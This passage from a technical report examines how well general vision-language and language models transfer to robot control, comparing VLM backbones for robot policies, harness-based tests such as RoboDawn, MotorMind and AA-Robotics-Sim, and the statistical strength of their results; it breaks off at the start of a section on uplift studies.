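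Training copies recorded demonstrations. For each recorded moment the model predicts a movement, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error

L = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + BCE(*g*, *ĝ*),

where *a* is the predicted movement, *â* is the one in the recording, and *g* and *ĝ* are the predicted and recorded states of the gripper. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct gripper state a lower probability. (The researchers actually used a variant of the first term that punishes large errors less steeply.) Nothing in this formula depends on whether the robot completes the task. A model can match the recordings closely on average and still miss the cube by a centimetre at the moment of grasping.

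Roboticists call the result a policy, which is a program that maps what a robot senses to what it does. They call the VLM inside it the backbone.

### Nine backbones compared

Zhang and colleagues applied this procedure to nine VLMs with the same settings. Six are general-purpose Qwen models from Alibaba, whose Qwen team took part in the study. Two are PaliGemma models, which are meant to be easy to adapt to new tasks. Kosmos-2, the smallest and oldest of the nine, specialises in locating named objects in an image.

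The researchers tested the policies on three suites of simulated tasks. On Calvin, a policy trains in three scenes and then attempts chains of five tabletop tasks in a fourth scene with different colours. The score is the average number of tasks it completes per chain. On SimplerEnv, a policy trains on recordings of a real robot and then attempts four simulated tasks, such as picking up a carrot. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks.

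| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
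| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

Kosmos-2 came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Size did not help much, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3VL scored below the 2-billion-parameter version on all three test suites.

The study also compared these results with the VLMs' scores on standard tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, reading documents and understanding video. Higher scores went with better robot performance on Calvin (correlation 0.84), but not on SimplerEnv (−0.36) or Libero-Long (−0.19).

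None of these correlations is very reliable. Most of the general tests do not suit the two PaliGemma models or Kosmos-2, so the researchers estimated these three models' general ability from a few specialised tests and then lowered the estimates. The same three models have the lowest Calvin scores, so the 0.84 may mostly reflect a gap between the Qwen family and the rest. With only nine models, the 95% interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.83 to 0.40, so a modest positive relation is still possible.

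Kosmos-2's first place also depends on a single task, stacking one cube on another. It succeeded in 7 of 24 trials (29%), while seven of the other eight models never did. Without that task, Kosmos-2 would have finished behind four of the other models. The results are good evidence against a strong general link between test scores and robot skill, but weaker evidence that there is no link at all.

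### What pretraining contributes

Three of the models performed much worse when Zhang and colleagues trained them from random starting values instead of pretrained ones, with everything else unchanged. Qwen2.5VL-7B fell from 4.06 to 1.77 tasks on Calvin and from 46.8% to 18.2% on SimplerEnv. PaliGemma 1 fell from 3.51 to 1.13 tasks and from 55.3% to 14.5%.

But a network that starts from random values is a weak baseline. With billions of parameters, it has to learn even to recognise objects from the demonstrations alone. A developer without a VLM would normally choose a smaller network or collect far more data, as Generalist did for GEN-1. The collapse shows that pretraining can make up for a shortage of robot data, but not whether robots need a VLM when data is plentiful, or how much of the benefit comes from text rather than images.

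To find out which parts of the VLM mattered, the researchers froze some of them so that training on demonstrations could not change them. Freezing the vision encoder lowered Qwen2.5VL-7B's score on Calvin from 4.06 to 2.82 tasks, and PaliGemma 1's from 3.51 to 0.50. A lack of adjustable parameters cannot explain this, because Qwen2.5VL-7B still had 7.6 billion of them with its encoder frozen, twice as many as the whole of Qwen2.5VL-3B, which scored 3.86. Freezing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, lowered scores by at most 0.18 tasks. This does not show that the language side is unimportant, because the rest of the language model could still change.

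The encoder may need retraining because VLMs train mostly on photographs and must adapt to simulated graphics. To test this, the researchers converted the movements in a set of real-robot recordings into tokens and trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict them from the real images, as if answering questions. They then turned the model into a policy with its encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the earlier training could change the encoder, but only to 28.0% when it could change the language model alone.

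The images were real, so practice with simulated graphics cannot explain this gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that answering questions about an image and guiding a gripper require different visual information. For example, "left of the plate" answers a question about where a spoon is, but guiding a gripper to it also requires the angle of the handle.

But the extra training on actions helped little when the encoder could learn throughout. The policy succeeded in 56.3% of trials without it and 59.4% with it, a difference of three successes in 96 trials. The extra training used the same recordings as the later training, so it mainly gave the encoder a chance to learn from them before its weights were frozen.

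If VLMs learn the wrong things about images, training them on questions closer to a robot's work might help. The study tried seven versions of this training, including pointing to a location, estimating sizes and distances, judging which way a robot will move next, and producing depth maps. The VLMs improved at the questions, in one case by 60% on the matching test, but none of the seven versions produced a better policy on Calvin. The losses were small, from 0.01 to 0.18 tasks. Forecasters who treat scores on spatial-reasoning tests as a sign of progress in robotics could therefore be misled.

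*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) had more success with further pretraining aimed at robot control. Replacing only the backbone's parameters, while keeping the added network, demonstrations and training budget the same, raised scores by 7.6 to 21.4 points. Some VLMs are evidently better starting points for a robot than others, but a VLM's general ability does not reliably predict which.

All the VLM4VLA results come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues avoided physical robots because it is hard to run fair, reproducible tests on them. They also tested no model larger than about 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

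### Weaker and much larger backbones

Comparing a weak VLM with a strong one gives a clearer result. In *VLA Foundry*, a Toyota Research Institute study, Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM from scratch. Its language model scored 26% on a multiple-choice exam, which is close to guessing. They built policies on both this VLM and Qwen3-VL 2B, using the same action network design. On 16 simulated tasks, the Qwen-based policy scored about 23 percentage points higher than the best multi-task policy built on the weaker VLM.

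The backbone also affected how much a robot gained from practising other tasks. With Qwen, a policy trained on many tasks at once did better than policies trained on one task each, but with the weaker VLM it did worse. The two backbones differ in size and design as well as general ability, so the cause is uncertain. Even so, the result suggests that a robot gains a lot when its backbone goes from barely competent to competent. The nine VLMs in VLM4VLA were probably all competent already, which would explain why differences between them mattered less.

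Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models in *ScaleVLA*. They attached the same action network to VLMs with 2 to 552 billion parameters and froze the VLMs, so training changed only the added parts. Up to 32 billion parameters, the gains from size were small or uneven. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects and surroundings in Libero's tasks, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 22.8%, while a related model with 2 billion scored 29.3%. But the largest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 45.1%, and no other model scored above 31.3%.

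The altered tasks matter because ordinary scores on Libero can be misleading. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) notes that performance can drop sharply when the viewpoint, wording or layout changes. It proposes comparing VLAs with a simple program that finds the moments in the demonstrations most similar to the current one and repeats the actions that followed. In ScaleVLA, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy succeeded 93.2% of the time on one of Libero's suites, but 11.6% once the researchers changed the surroundings.

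The policy with the largest backbone also needed fewer demonstrations. On the same suite, it reached 87.8% after 10 demonstrations per task, while a policy with a 2-billion-parameter backbone needed 50 to reach 85.6%. With 50 demonstrations, however, a 32-billion-parameter backbone did as well as the largest one. A very large VLM therefore helped most when robot data was scarce, which is usually the case.

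Yu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the largest backbone and in 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter one. The robot failed only when inserting the plug. This would be surprising if digital training helped only with planning, because lining up a plug takes precise control. But a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the backbones performed equally well. A policy with a smaller backbone that had already trained on a lot of robot data succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts.

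The largest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, may lead partly for reasons other than its size. It comes from a different family than the other models, and its policy received 568 tokens per observation in one of the simulated suites, compared with 212 for the others. The extra tokens may have carried useful visual detail. Freezing the VLMs also favours those whose image features already suit robots. Smaller VLMs might have caught up if training had adjusted their encoders, since VLM4VLA found that freezing the encoder hurts performance.

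The experiment weakens the objection that large models are too slow to control robots. The action network takes the VLM's internal state as input, so the VLM doesn't have to generate text. On four high-end graphics chips, the largest policy produced a batch of movements in 216 milliseconds, less than twice the time that the policy with a 2-billion-parameter backbone took on one chip.

### Pretraining on other robot tasks

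Robots can also learn from other physical tasks, which provides a useful comparison with learning from text and images. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. The team then trained copies of it further on single tasks and compared each with a model trained only on that task. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots, in random order, and the evaluators did not know which model they were watching.

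Overall, the pretrained models did better than the specialists, or matched them with a third to a fifth of the task data. In a test of setting a breakfast table, the pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. Pretraining helped most under unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the pretrained models clearly beat the specialists on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team changed things such as lighting, colours and camera positions.

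There were exceptions. When asked to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the pretrained model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, well below the specialist. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position.

Both kinds of model used small image and text encoders from CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The difference between them therefore shows transfer from physical tasks to other physical tasks, not from text and images. Transfer between physical tasks seems fairly dependable, and the evidence for it includes far more real-robot trials than the studies of VLM backbones do.

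The Qwen-based policy in VLA Foundry later beat this team's multi-task model by more than 20 percentage points in simulation, even though Mercat and colleagues did not use the public datasets that the earlier model was trained on. This suggests that a good VLM can add something that robot data did not. But the newer policy is also nearly four times as large, which may explain part of the improvement.

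### VLMs that write movements as text

An action network added to a VLM starts out untrained, so it may fail to use some of what the VLM has learned. Two papers from late 2026 don't add one.

In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had VLMs write each movement as ordinary text. The text gives a direction and distance in centimetres, an axis and angle of rotation, and how far to open the gripper. To make these numbers meaningful, the researchers drew the gripper's axes on the image from the robot's wrist camera and supplied the distance to the nearest surface ahead.

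A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters could already do some simple tasks this way without any robot training. After the researchers trained it on demonstrations, it averaged 75.5% across twelve real-world tasks, including folding a T-shirt and hanging a cup on a peg. π0-FAST, a VLA that had already trained on large robot datasets, averaged 77.8%. General pretraining and a suitable way of expressing movements largely made up for the lack of robot pretraining.

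The skill also carried over from one robot arm to another. Yi and colleagues trained the model on a UR3 arm, which has six joints, and then used it on a Flexiv arm with seven. Average success on six tasks barely changed, from 63.9% to 62.2%. The main reason is that the model specifies how the gripper should move, and conventional software calculates the joint angles for whichever arm is in use. The model therefore did not have to learn the low-level control of the new arm.

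Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*. They trained nanoAstra, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,310 hours of real-world recordings. More than half came from people using hand-held grippers without a robot. The model outputs short commands such as "move x +5.0", along with a description of its progress.

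The researchers tested how well models trained on real recordings performed simulated tasks without any training in simulation. They did not separately test a change of arm. On RoboTwin, a suite of 50 two-armed tasks, nanoAstra succeeded in 17.8% of attempts, compared with 10.8% for the best VLA tested. On the harder RoboDojo suite, nanoAstra succeeded in 4.75% of attempts, and no VLA tested exceeded 0.25%. These are large relative improvements, but nanoAstra still failed in most attempts.

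The RoboTwin results also show that training on robot data raised scores more than using a larger general model. Without robot training or time to reason first, Qwen3.5 scored 3.2% with 9 billion parameters and 4.0% with 397 billion. Making the model 44 times larger added less than one percentage point, while training the smaller one on robot data added 14.6. Reasoning before acting raised the models without robot training to between 8% and 11%, so their general abilities were of some use. But with reasoning, the 397-billion-parameter model still did no better than one with 35 billion.

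After robot training, nanoAstra was the best robot policy in the comparison, but the training also made it somewhat worse at digital tasks. Guo and colleagues mixed in general questions to prevent this, but its score still fell from 58.6% to 53.1% on an exam covering many subjects, and from 47.3% to 41.0% on a test of reasoning about physical scenes.

These experiments are hard to reconcile with strict causal independence, since pretraining on text and images improves robot policies and reduces the number of demonstrations they need. But a better general model does not reliably make a better robot policy, and a new VLM's better results on general tests are little reason to expect improvement when it is used as a backbone, at least among competent models of up to about 30 billion parameters. ScaleVLA is the main reason to think that much larger models may be different. A more convincing test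 would compare small and very large models from the same family, give them the same visual detail, and let training adjust their vision encoders.

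## Tests that put general-purpose models in control of robots

In most of the training experiments, researchers altered a VLM before using it on a robot. A more direct test of transfer is to take a general-purpose model as its developer released it, connect it to a robot, and count how often the robot completes a task. The model controls the robot through a harness, which is software that shows the model camera images and turns its replies into movements. If digital and physical capability were independent, the best digital models should do no better on these tests than poor ones. In mid-2026 nearly all models failed, so the tests gave little evidence either way. By the end of the year, some models completed many of the tasks.

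### How a harness works

Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, describe RoboDawn, a harness for robot arms that works in rounds. In round *t*, the model outputs a short list of commands,

*a*ₜ = π(*L*, *E*, *D*, *I*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *F*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ),

where π is the model, whose parameters never change. *L* is the instruction, *E* describes the robot and its workspace, and *D* contains any worked examples. The other inputs change from round to round: *I* is the camera images, *x* is the measured state of the robot, *F* is a report on what the last commands did, and *M* is a record of earlier rounds.

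The commands resemble video game controls. The model can move either gripper along an axis, turn it, or open and close it, by at most 20 centimetres or 90 degrees per command. A grid on the images helps it work out where things are. For each command, conventional software calculates the joint movements, carries them out and waits for the arm to stop before the next one. The model therefore decides where the gripper should go, but it does almost no low-level control and never has to react mid-movement.

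This division of labour has a large effect on results. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues reported tests in which the same models controlled robots in several ways. When the models had to drive the joints directly, they mostly failed, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their responses. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Models did better when they wrote a Python program to control the robot, and the best programs balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. With a ready-made walking controller that needed only a speed and direction, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks.

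Berman and colleagues also tested models at roughly RoboDawn's level of control, where the model chooses how the gripper moves. On kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove, the best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts and several others never succeeded. Understanding Robots compares this with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised VLA.

### GPT-6 Astra and the mix of tasks

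GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did far better. Robocurve, an independent tester of robot models, tested whether models could use an arm to place a block in a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%, according to Understanding Robots. People also posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers, driving a car in a parking lot and, after five iterations, painting a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Such videos show only that a model succeeded at least once, so tests with a fixed set of tasks are better evidence.

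RoboDojo, from researchers at the University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, drew the most attention of these tests. Its simulated part has 42 tasks in five categories: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open tasks. In one task the robot inserts tubes into a rack, which takes precision. In another it arranges number tiles to form the largest possible number, which takes only basic handling but requires knowing how numbers work. Astra briefly had the highest average score of any model because it did well on tasks like the number tiles, but Understanding Robots found that the best specialised models did better on tasks like the tubes.

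Figures in the RoboDawn paper show that a small change in the mix of tasks could have changed the ranking. Astra, using a different harness from RoboDawn, succeeded in 22.6% of attempts, while DM0.5, the best specialised model listed, succeeded in 19.3%. If both figures are averages over all 42 tasks, Astra's average lead of 3.24 percentage points adds up to 136 points. Adding two tasks on which DM0.5 beat Astra by 70 points each would then have put DM0.5 first.

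*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in more detail, using another harness. It put Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general-purpose model chosen for its balance of speed and ability, in control of a simulated arm. It compared this model with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that had trained on the test's tasks. Both attempted tasks from LIBERO-PRO, first in their original form and then with different wording, objects, positions or goals.

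| What changed | π0.5, trained on the tasks (%) | MotorMind, no robot training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.3 | 66.7 |
| Wording | 98.3 | 58.3 |
| Objects | 95.0 | 46.7 |
| Positions | 36.7 | 51.7 |
| Task | 23.3 | 58.3 |

The VLA, π0.5, did far better than MotorMind's general-purpose model when the required movements stayed the same, but worse when the positions or the task changed. Over all four kinds of change, π0.5 averaged 63.3% and MotorMind 53.8%, but a test that changed only positions and tasks would have put MotorMind ahead by 25 points. Without training on these tasks, π0.5 never succeeded.

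The right mix of test tasks depends on what the robot is for. A laboratory that needs a robot to rack tubes all day does not need it to put number tiles in order, but someone who wants help around the house cannot list every request in advance. Forecasters can learn more from the separate scores for knowledge and precision than from the average. RoboDojo now lists systems like Astra separately from specialised models, which avoids a misleading overall winner but makes the two approaches harder to compare.

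The specialised models compared here are also mainly those that outsiders can run. Understanding Robots points out that hardly any leading American robotics company has submitted its best model to independent tests. π0.5, the main exception, dates from 2025. Astra therefore briefly led the specialised models on the list, but these may not be the best that exist.

### What one example adds

Astra performed much better with the RoboDawn harness. It succeeded in 35.7% of attempts on RoboDojo without seeing an example of the task, and in 47.2% after seeing one. Eight of the 42 tasks are open tasks, for which the specialised models may have had no training data. Without those eight, RoboDawn's success rate with one example was still 43.3%, more than twice DM0.5's score, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain its lead.

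The example is a recording of a robot completing the task in a different scene. Guo and colleagues convert the recording into commands the model can use, and a vision-language model (VLM) adds a short explanation of each step. The model controlling the robot receives all this along with its instructions, just as a user might paste a sample letter into a chatbot for it to follow.

On RoboTwin's 50 two-armed tasks, one example raised Astra's success rate from 53.2% to 73.6%. Two VLAs trained on 50 demonstrations of every task, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, scored 46.0% and 50.4%. RoboDawn made ten attempts per task, or 500 in all, so chance could explain the three-point lead over LingBot-VLA that Astra had without an example, but not its 23-point lead with one. However, the VLAs were trained in tidy scenes and tested in altered ones, which favors a model with broad knowledge. The success rates also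 don't account for time, and Astra's approach is much slower.

Examples beyond the first added little. The success rate of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 47.0% to 62.2% with one example and 65.4% with four, then fell to 62.7% with eight. A single example probably supplies most of what the written instructions leave out, such as how the scene changes when the gripper rotates, and the model probably already has the other knowledge it can use.

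Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When the same Gemini model had no examples and could not reason before acting, its success rate dropped from 47.0% to 34.8%. This is direct evidence of transfer, because reasoning in text before answering is one of the main ways language models got better at mathematics and code. Good reasoning is of limited use to a robot if the model misjudges where objects are, and success dropped further, to 32.4%, without the grid.

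A model that fails one of these tests may still be able to control a robot. Astra's score on RoboDojo more than doubled without any change to the model. A low score in the first weeks after a release may only mean that nobody has built a good harness yet, and later improvements to the harness can be mistaken for progress in the model.

### Which judgements fail

Success rates do not show where a model goes wrong, so Li and colleagues also tested its judgements separately. They wrote 240 questions about scenes from robot tasks, 80 for each of three judgements: which type of action to take next, whether the last action had brought the robot closer to its current goal, and whether the robot had reached that goal.

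| Model | Next action (%) | Progress (%) | Completion (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 0.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 18.8 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 3.0 |

All six models in the study, including the four shown here, did worst at choosing the next action. The scores seem consistent with the idea that models understand a scene better than they can act in it, but they do not establish that choosing actions is a special weakness. Li and colleagues warn that the kinds of question offer different sets of answers, so the percentages do not measure equal difficulty. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, but fewer of those with several possible actions. If guessing gave 20% on the action questions, Astra would have covered 50% of the distance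 from guessing to a perfect score on actions, 53% on progress and 65% on completion. The small Qwen model would have covered 20%, 10% and 30%, making progress its weakest judgement.

The differences between models are easier to interpret. Astra did best on all three kinds of question but took about 30 times as long as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cosmos3-Nano, which NVIDIA designed for physical settings, did worse overall than the two general-purpose Flash models. Its specialised training clearly did not make up for its weaker general ability, but it is a small model, so this does not show that such training is useless.

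MotorMind's failures also came more from poor perception and judgement than from not knowing which movement to make. The most common errors were choosing the wrong object or place, and the model also often declared a task complete too early. In a RoboDawn pouring task, the model similarly stopped before there was enough liquid in the cup. Laboratories have good reasons to fix such errors for digital work too, since clicking the wrong button or stopping halfway through a task makes an agent worse at office work.

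Li and colleagues found some evidence that better models help. When they replaced Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GPT-6 Sol, success on the unaltered tasks rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. But every success rate on the three groups of tasks was a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per group, or 30 per model. With so few attempts, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. RoboDawn's larger trials are more convincing. When given one example, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 43.2% of the time on RoboTwin, 30 points less than Astra.

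### A humanoid body

Tabletop robot arms are among the easier robots for a language model to control. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim, which had nine models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave each model five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks. The model then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, and could keep only the notes and code it had written in practice.

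Laurente-Ticong reports the nine models' average scores out of 100, including credit for partly finished tasks. The table pairs successive versions of the same model where the test included both.

| Model line | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | GPT-6: 46.1 | GPT-6.2: 71.0 |
| GPT Sol | GPT-6.1: 33.1 | GPT-6.2: 53.7 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: 29.1 | 5.2: 57.5 |
| Gemini 4 | Argon: 45.5 | Neon: 46.2 |
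| Claude Opus | not tested | 5.5: 48.2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 71.0 is an average of very uneven results. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also excelled at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. It fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. If it completed all ten attempts at each of those four tasks, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six.

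The weak results come mainly from tasks that require a grip. None of the laundry reached the machine, and the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. A plate can slip, tilt or catch on the rack, whereas pressing a piano key takes accurate positioning but no grip. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once, possibly because they could not measure how hard the robot's fingers were pressing.

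Robots' Last Exam, the November 2026 test of complete work routines, also compares how models perform with and without a robot body. Its developers used the O*NET database to design simulated jobs in cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. No model finished any of the 16 routines with a robot body, but the best model finished five with free-floating grippers. Kiến Thức reports that this model, Claude Fable 5.2, also completed 46 of 80 separate tasks that started from a prepared scene. According to the article, the gap between single tasks and whole routines suggests that models struggle to keep track of long jobs.

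These results are weak evidence that long jobs pose a special difficulty. The totals of 80 tasks and 16 routines suggest that each routine consists of five tasks. If each task succeeds 46/80 = 57.5% of the time, independently of the others, a whole routine should succeed 0.575⁵ = 6% of the time, or about once in 16 routines. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. Some routines may be easier than others throughout, and the single tasks may have used different controls. But ordinary failures at single steps are enough to explain why so few routines succeeded.

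### What a ranking of nine models can show

If digital skill carries over to robots, models with higher general scores should also score higher on AA-Robotics-Sim. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 53 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score for mostly digital tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the nine models, had the same score, and the two also tied at 62 on the Coding Agent Index. On the humanoid, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 29.1, a 17-point difference caused by something that did not affect either digital score.

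Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored only 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index (53 versus 47) and 7 points higher on the Coding Agent Index, but 30 points higher on RoboTwin with RoboDawn. A forecast based only on the general scores would have missed most of the improvement in robot control.

One reason may be that the general scores leave out the digital skills that matter most to a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current index as mainly text-based and divides the weight equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company tests visual reasoning separately. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also emphasised computer use and 3D modelling, with demonstrations that included a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. A model that can place the parts of a transmission correctly is likely to be better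 at judging where a cup stands on a table. If so, the gain came from the transfer of digital spatial skills that the index hardly measures. Another possibility is that OpenAI trained the model on robot tasks, as Playground suspects of recent models in general.

Even with a full set of general scores, nine models would be too few to show how closely general ability and robot control are related. A rank correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.93, or from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one. The true uncertainty would be greater because the models are not independent. They come from three companies and five model lines, and successive versions share much of their design and training. Playground's correlation of 0.81 across 21 models is better evidence, though it has some of the same problems.

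Comparing successive versions of the same company's models avoids differences between companies. In all four pairs in the table, the later version did better on the humanoid, by 24.9, 20.6, 28.4 and 0.7 points. If each later version were equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of all four doing better would be 1 in 16. This is modest evidence that robot control improves as companies develop better general models. But it does not show that digital skill causes the improvement, since a company can improve digital skill and robot control separately in the same release.

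Rankings also vary from one robot test to another. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 13.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Robotics-Sim, but with the free-floating grippers of Robots' Last Exam it finished only one routine, while Fable 5.2 finished five. With only 16 routines, this reversal could be chance. If robot tests rank models differently, no digital score can closely match all of their rankings. Rankings of specialised VLAs also varied in VLM4VLA, where the backbone that came last on one set of tasks came first on another.

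### Real arms

A model that succeeds in simulation might fail on a real robot, but tests on real robots are slow and therefore small. Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials of Astra and Fable 5.1, even with six robots.

MotorMind was the more successful of the two harnesses on real hardware. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in control, a robot arm put a cube, a piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or box in 95% of 120 attempts. In half of the attempts, a person moved or replaced an object after the robot had started, and the arm succeeded in 92% of those. When the instructions described the object or destination without naming it, for example as "the food item", success rates on four tasks ranged from 60% to 100%, with five attempts at each.

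These tasks require little dexterity, however, because a bowl is a large target and the objects do not need careful handling. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that varied more in difficulty. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and no example, RoboDawn put a block in a basket in 9 of 10 attempts and stacked one block on another in 5 of 10. It failed all 10 attempts to fold a cloth, several of them only because the folds were not neat enough. Guo and colleagues suggest that folding is hard because the gripper has to turn a lot, and web text and images may contain less about rotation than about moving left or right. The cloth's softness is another plausible reason, and these trials cannot separate the two.

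Robocurve tested how much the controls matter on real arms. The task was to stand three bottles upright, and GPT-6 Astra was in control throughout. The original controls made the model wait for another AI response after each command. Robocurve then added tools, which it had developed through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that let Astra adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong gives the results for the same allowance of calls to the model:

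| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the controls made no difference, a gap in success this large would occur only about 3% of the time. The saving per success is even greater, because half of the attempts with the original controls failed. AI processing cost about $329 per success before the change and $12.72 after it, a 26-fold reduction. A coding agent helped build the new tools, so this is also a small example of digital skill improving physical performance without changing the model that controls the robot.

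### What carries over at each layer

Planning carries over best to robots. When Li and colleagues removed the part of MotorMind in which the model divides a task into smaller goals, the success rate fell from 66.7% to zero. When they kept the initial plan but did not let the model revise it, the rate fell to 36.7%. Much of a general-purpose model's value to a robot therefore comes from noticing that something has gone wrong and trying something else. RoboDawn also did better when it could keep trying for longer. With one example, its success rate on RoboDojo rose from 31.2% to 47.2% when the limit on commands increased from 60 to 240.

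Berman and colleagues found that the same skill improved across generations of Claude. On simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, most newer models did no better than older ones on the first attempt, but they improved much more on later attempts. Programmers also need to learn from failed attempts, so it makes sense that training on digital work would strengthen this skill. A robot that drops a block can pick it up and try again, but the skill is less useful when one mistake ends the task, such as breaking a plate.

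Language models can also plan for a VLA that controls the gripper. Berman and colleagues found that the VLA lost most of its performance when early models supervised it. Newer models were better at recognising when an action was about to fail, and they less often accepted the VLA's proposals without question. The best models had a slightly lower success rate than the VLA alone, but they helped on tasks that it could not do by itself. A general-purpose planner is therefore most useful when the specialised model faces something unfamiliar, which agrees with the LIBERO-PRO results.

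Current models can push, press and place objects, and they can pick up simple objects with a two-fingered gripper. They are much worse at tasks that involve fingers, rotation or the last few millimetres of an insertion. RoboDawn's commands may be part of the reason, since Guo and colleagues found them too coarse for small corrections near contact. In some of RoboDawn's failures, the model's commands were reasonable, but the arm hit nearby objects while executing them. Better control software might prevent such collisions, but it would help less with tasks in which the robot has to feel when an object starts to slip.

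Reaction speed carries over worst, because the methods that make models better at reasoning often make them slower. When Guo and colleagues measured RoboDawn's speed with the model Seed-2.1-Pro, each round took 9.7 seconds of thinking and 2.1 seconds of movement, so the robot stood still 82% of the time. π0.5 needed about a tenth of a second of computation for 2.7 seconds of movement. In one of Robocurve's tests, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to remove a sheet of paper from a bowl and put a block inside, while a specialised model took about seven seconds.

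Smaller models can react faster. MotorMind's Qwen model took 0.28 seconds per question in Li and colleagues' test of judgements. In simulation, the MotorMind harness completed four of five tasks with objects on a moving conveyor, while the best alternative completed two. But the Qwen model chose the right next action in only 36% of the test questions. For now, a developer who uses a general-purpose model must choose between good judgement and quick reactions, or combine a slow model with a fast one.

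Slow models may already be useful for arms fixed to a laboratory bench. A walking robot needs faster reactions and may lose its internet connection. Astra is far too large to run on board. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that robots would therefore probably still need a small local model. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Current tests cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how fast large models become as well as on their knowledge.

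## Trials in which AI programs a robot or guides a person's hands

A model that is too slow to steer a robot can still write the program that steers it, or tell a person what to do with their hands. The model's own work is entirely digital in both cases, so an improvement in the physical result counts against causal independence. Researchers can measure the improvement with an uplift study, in which they give AI to a random half of the participants and withhold it from the rest. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' performance on the same tasks. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more or less skilled than those who don't.

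### Project Fetch

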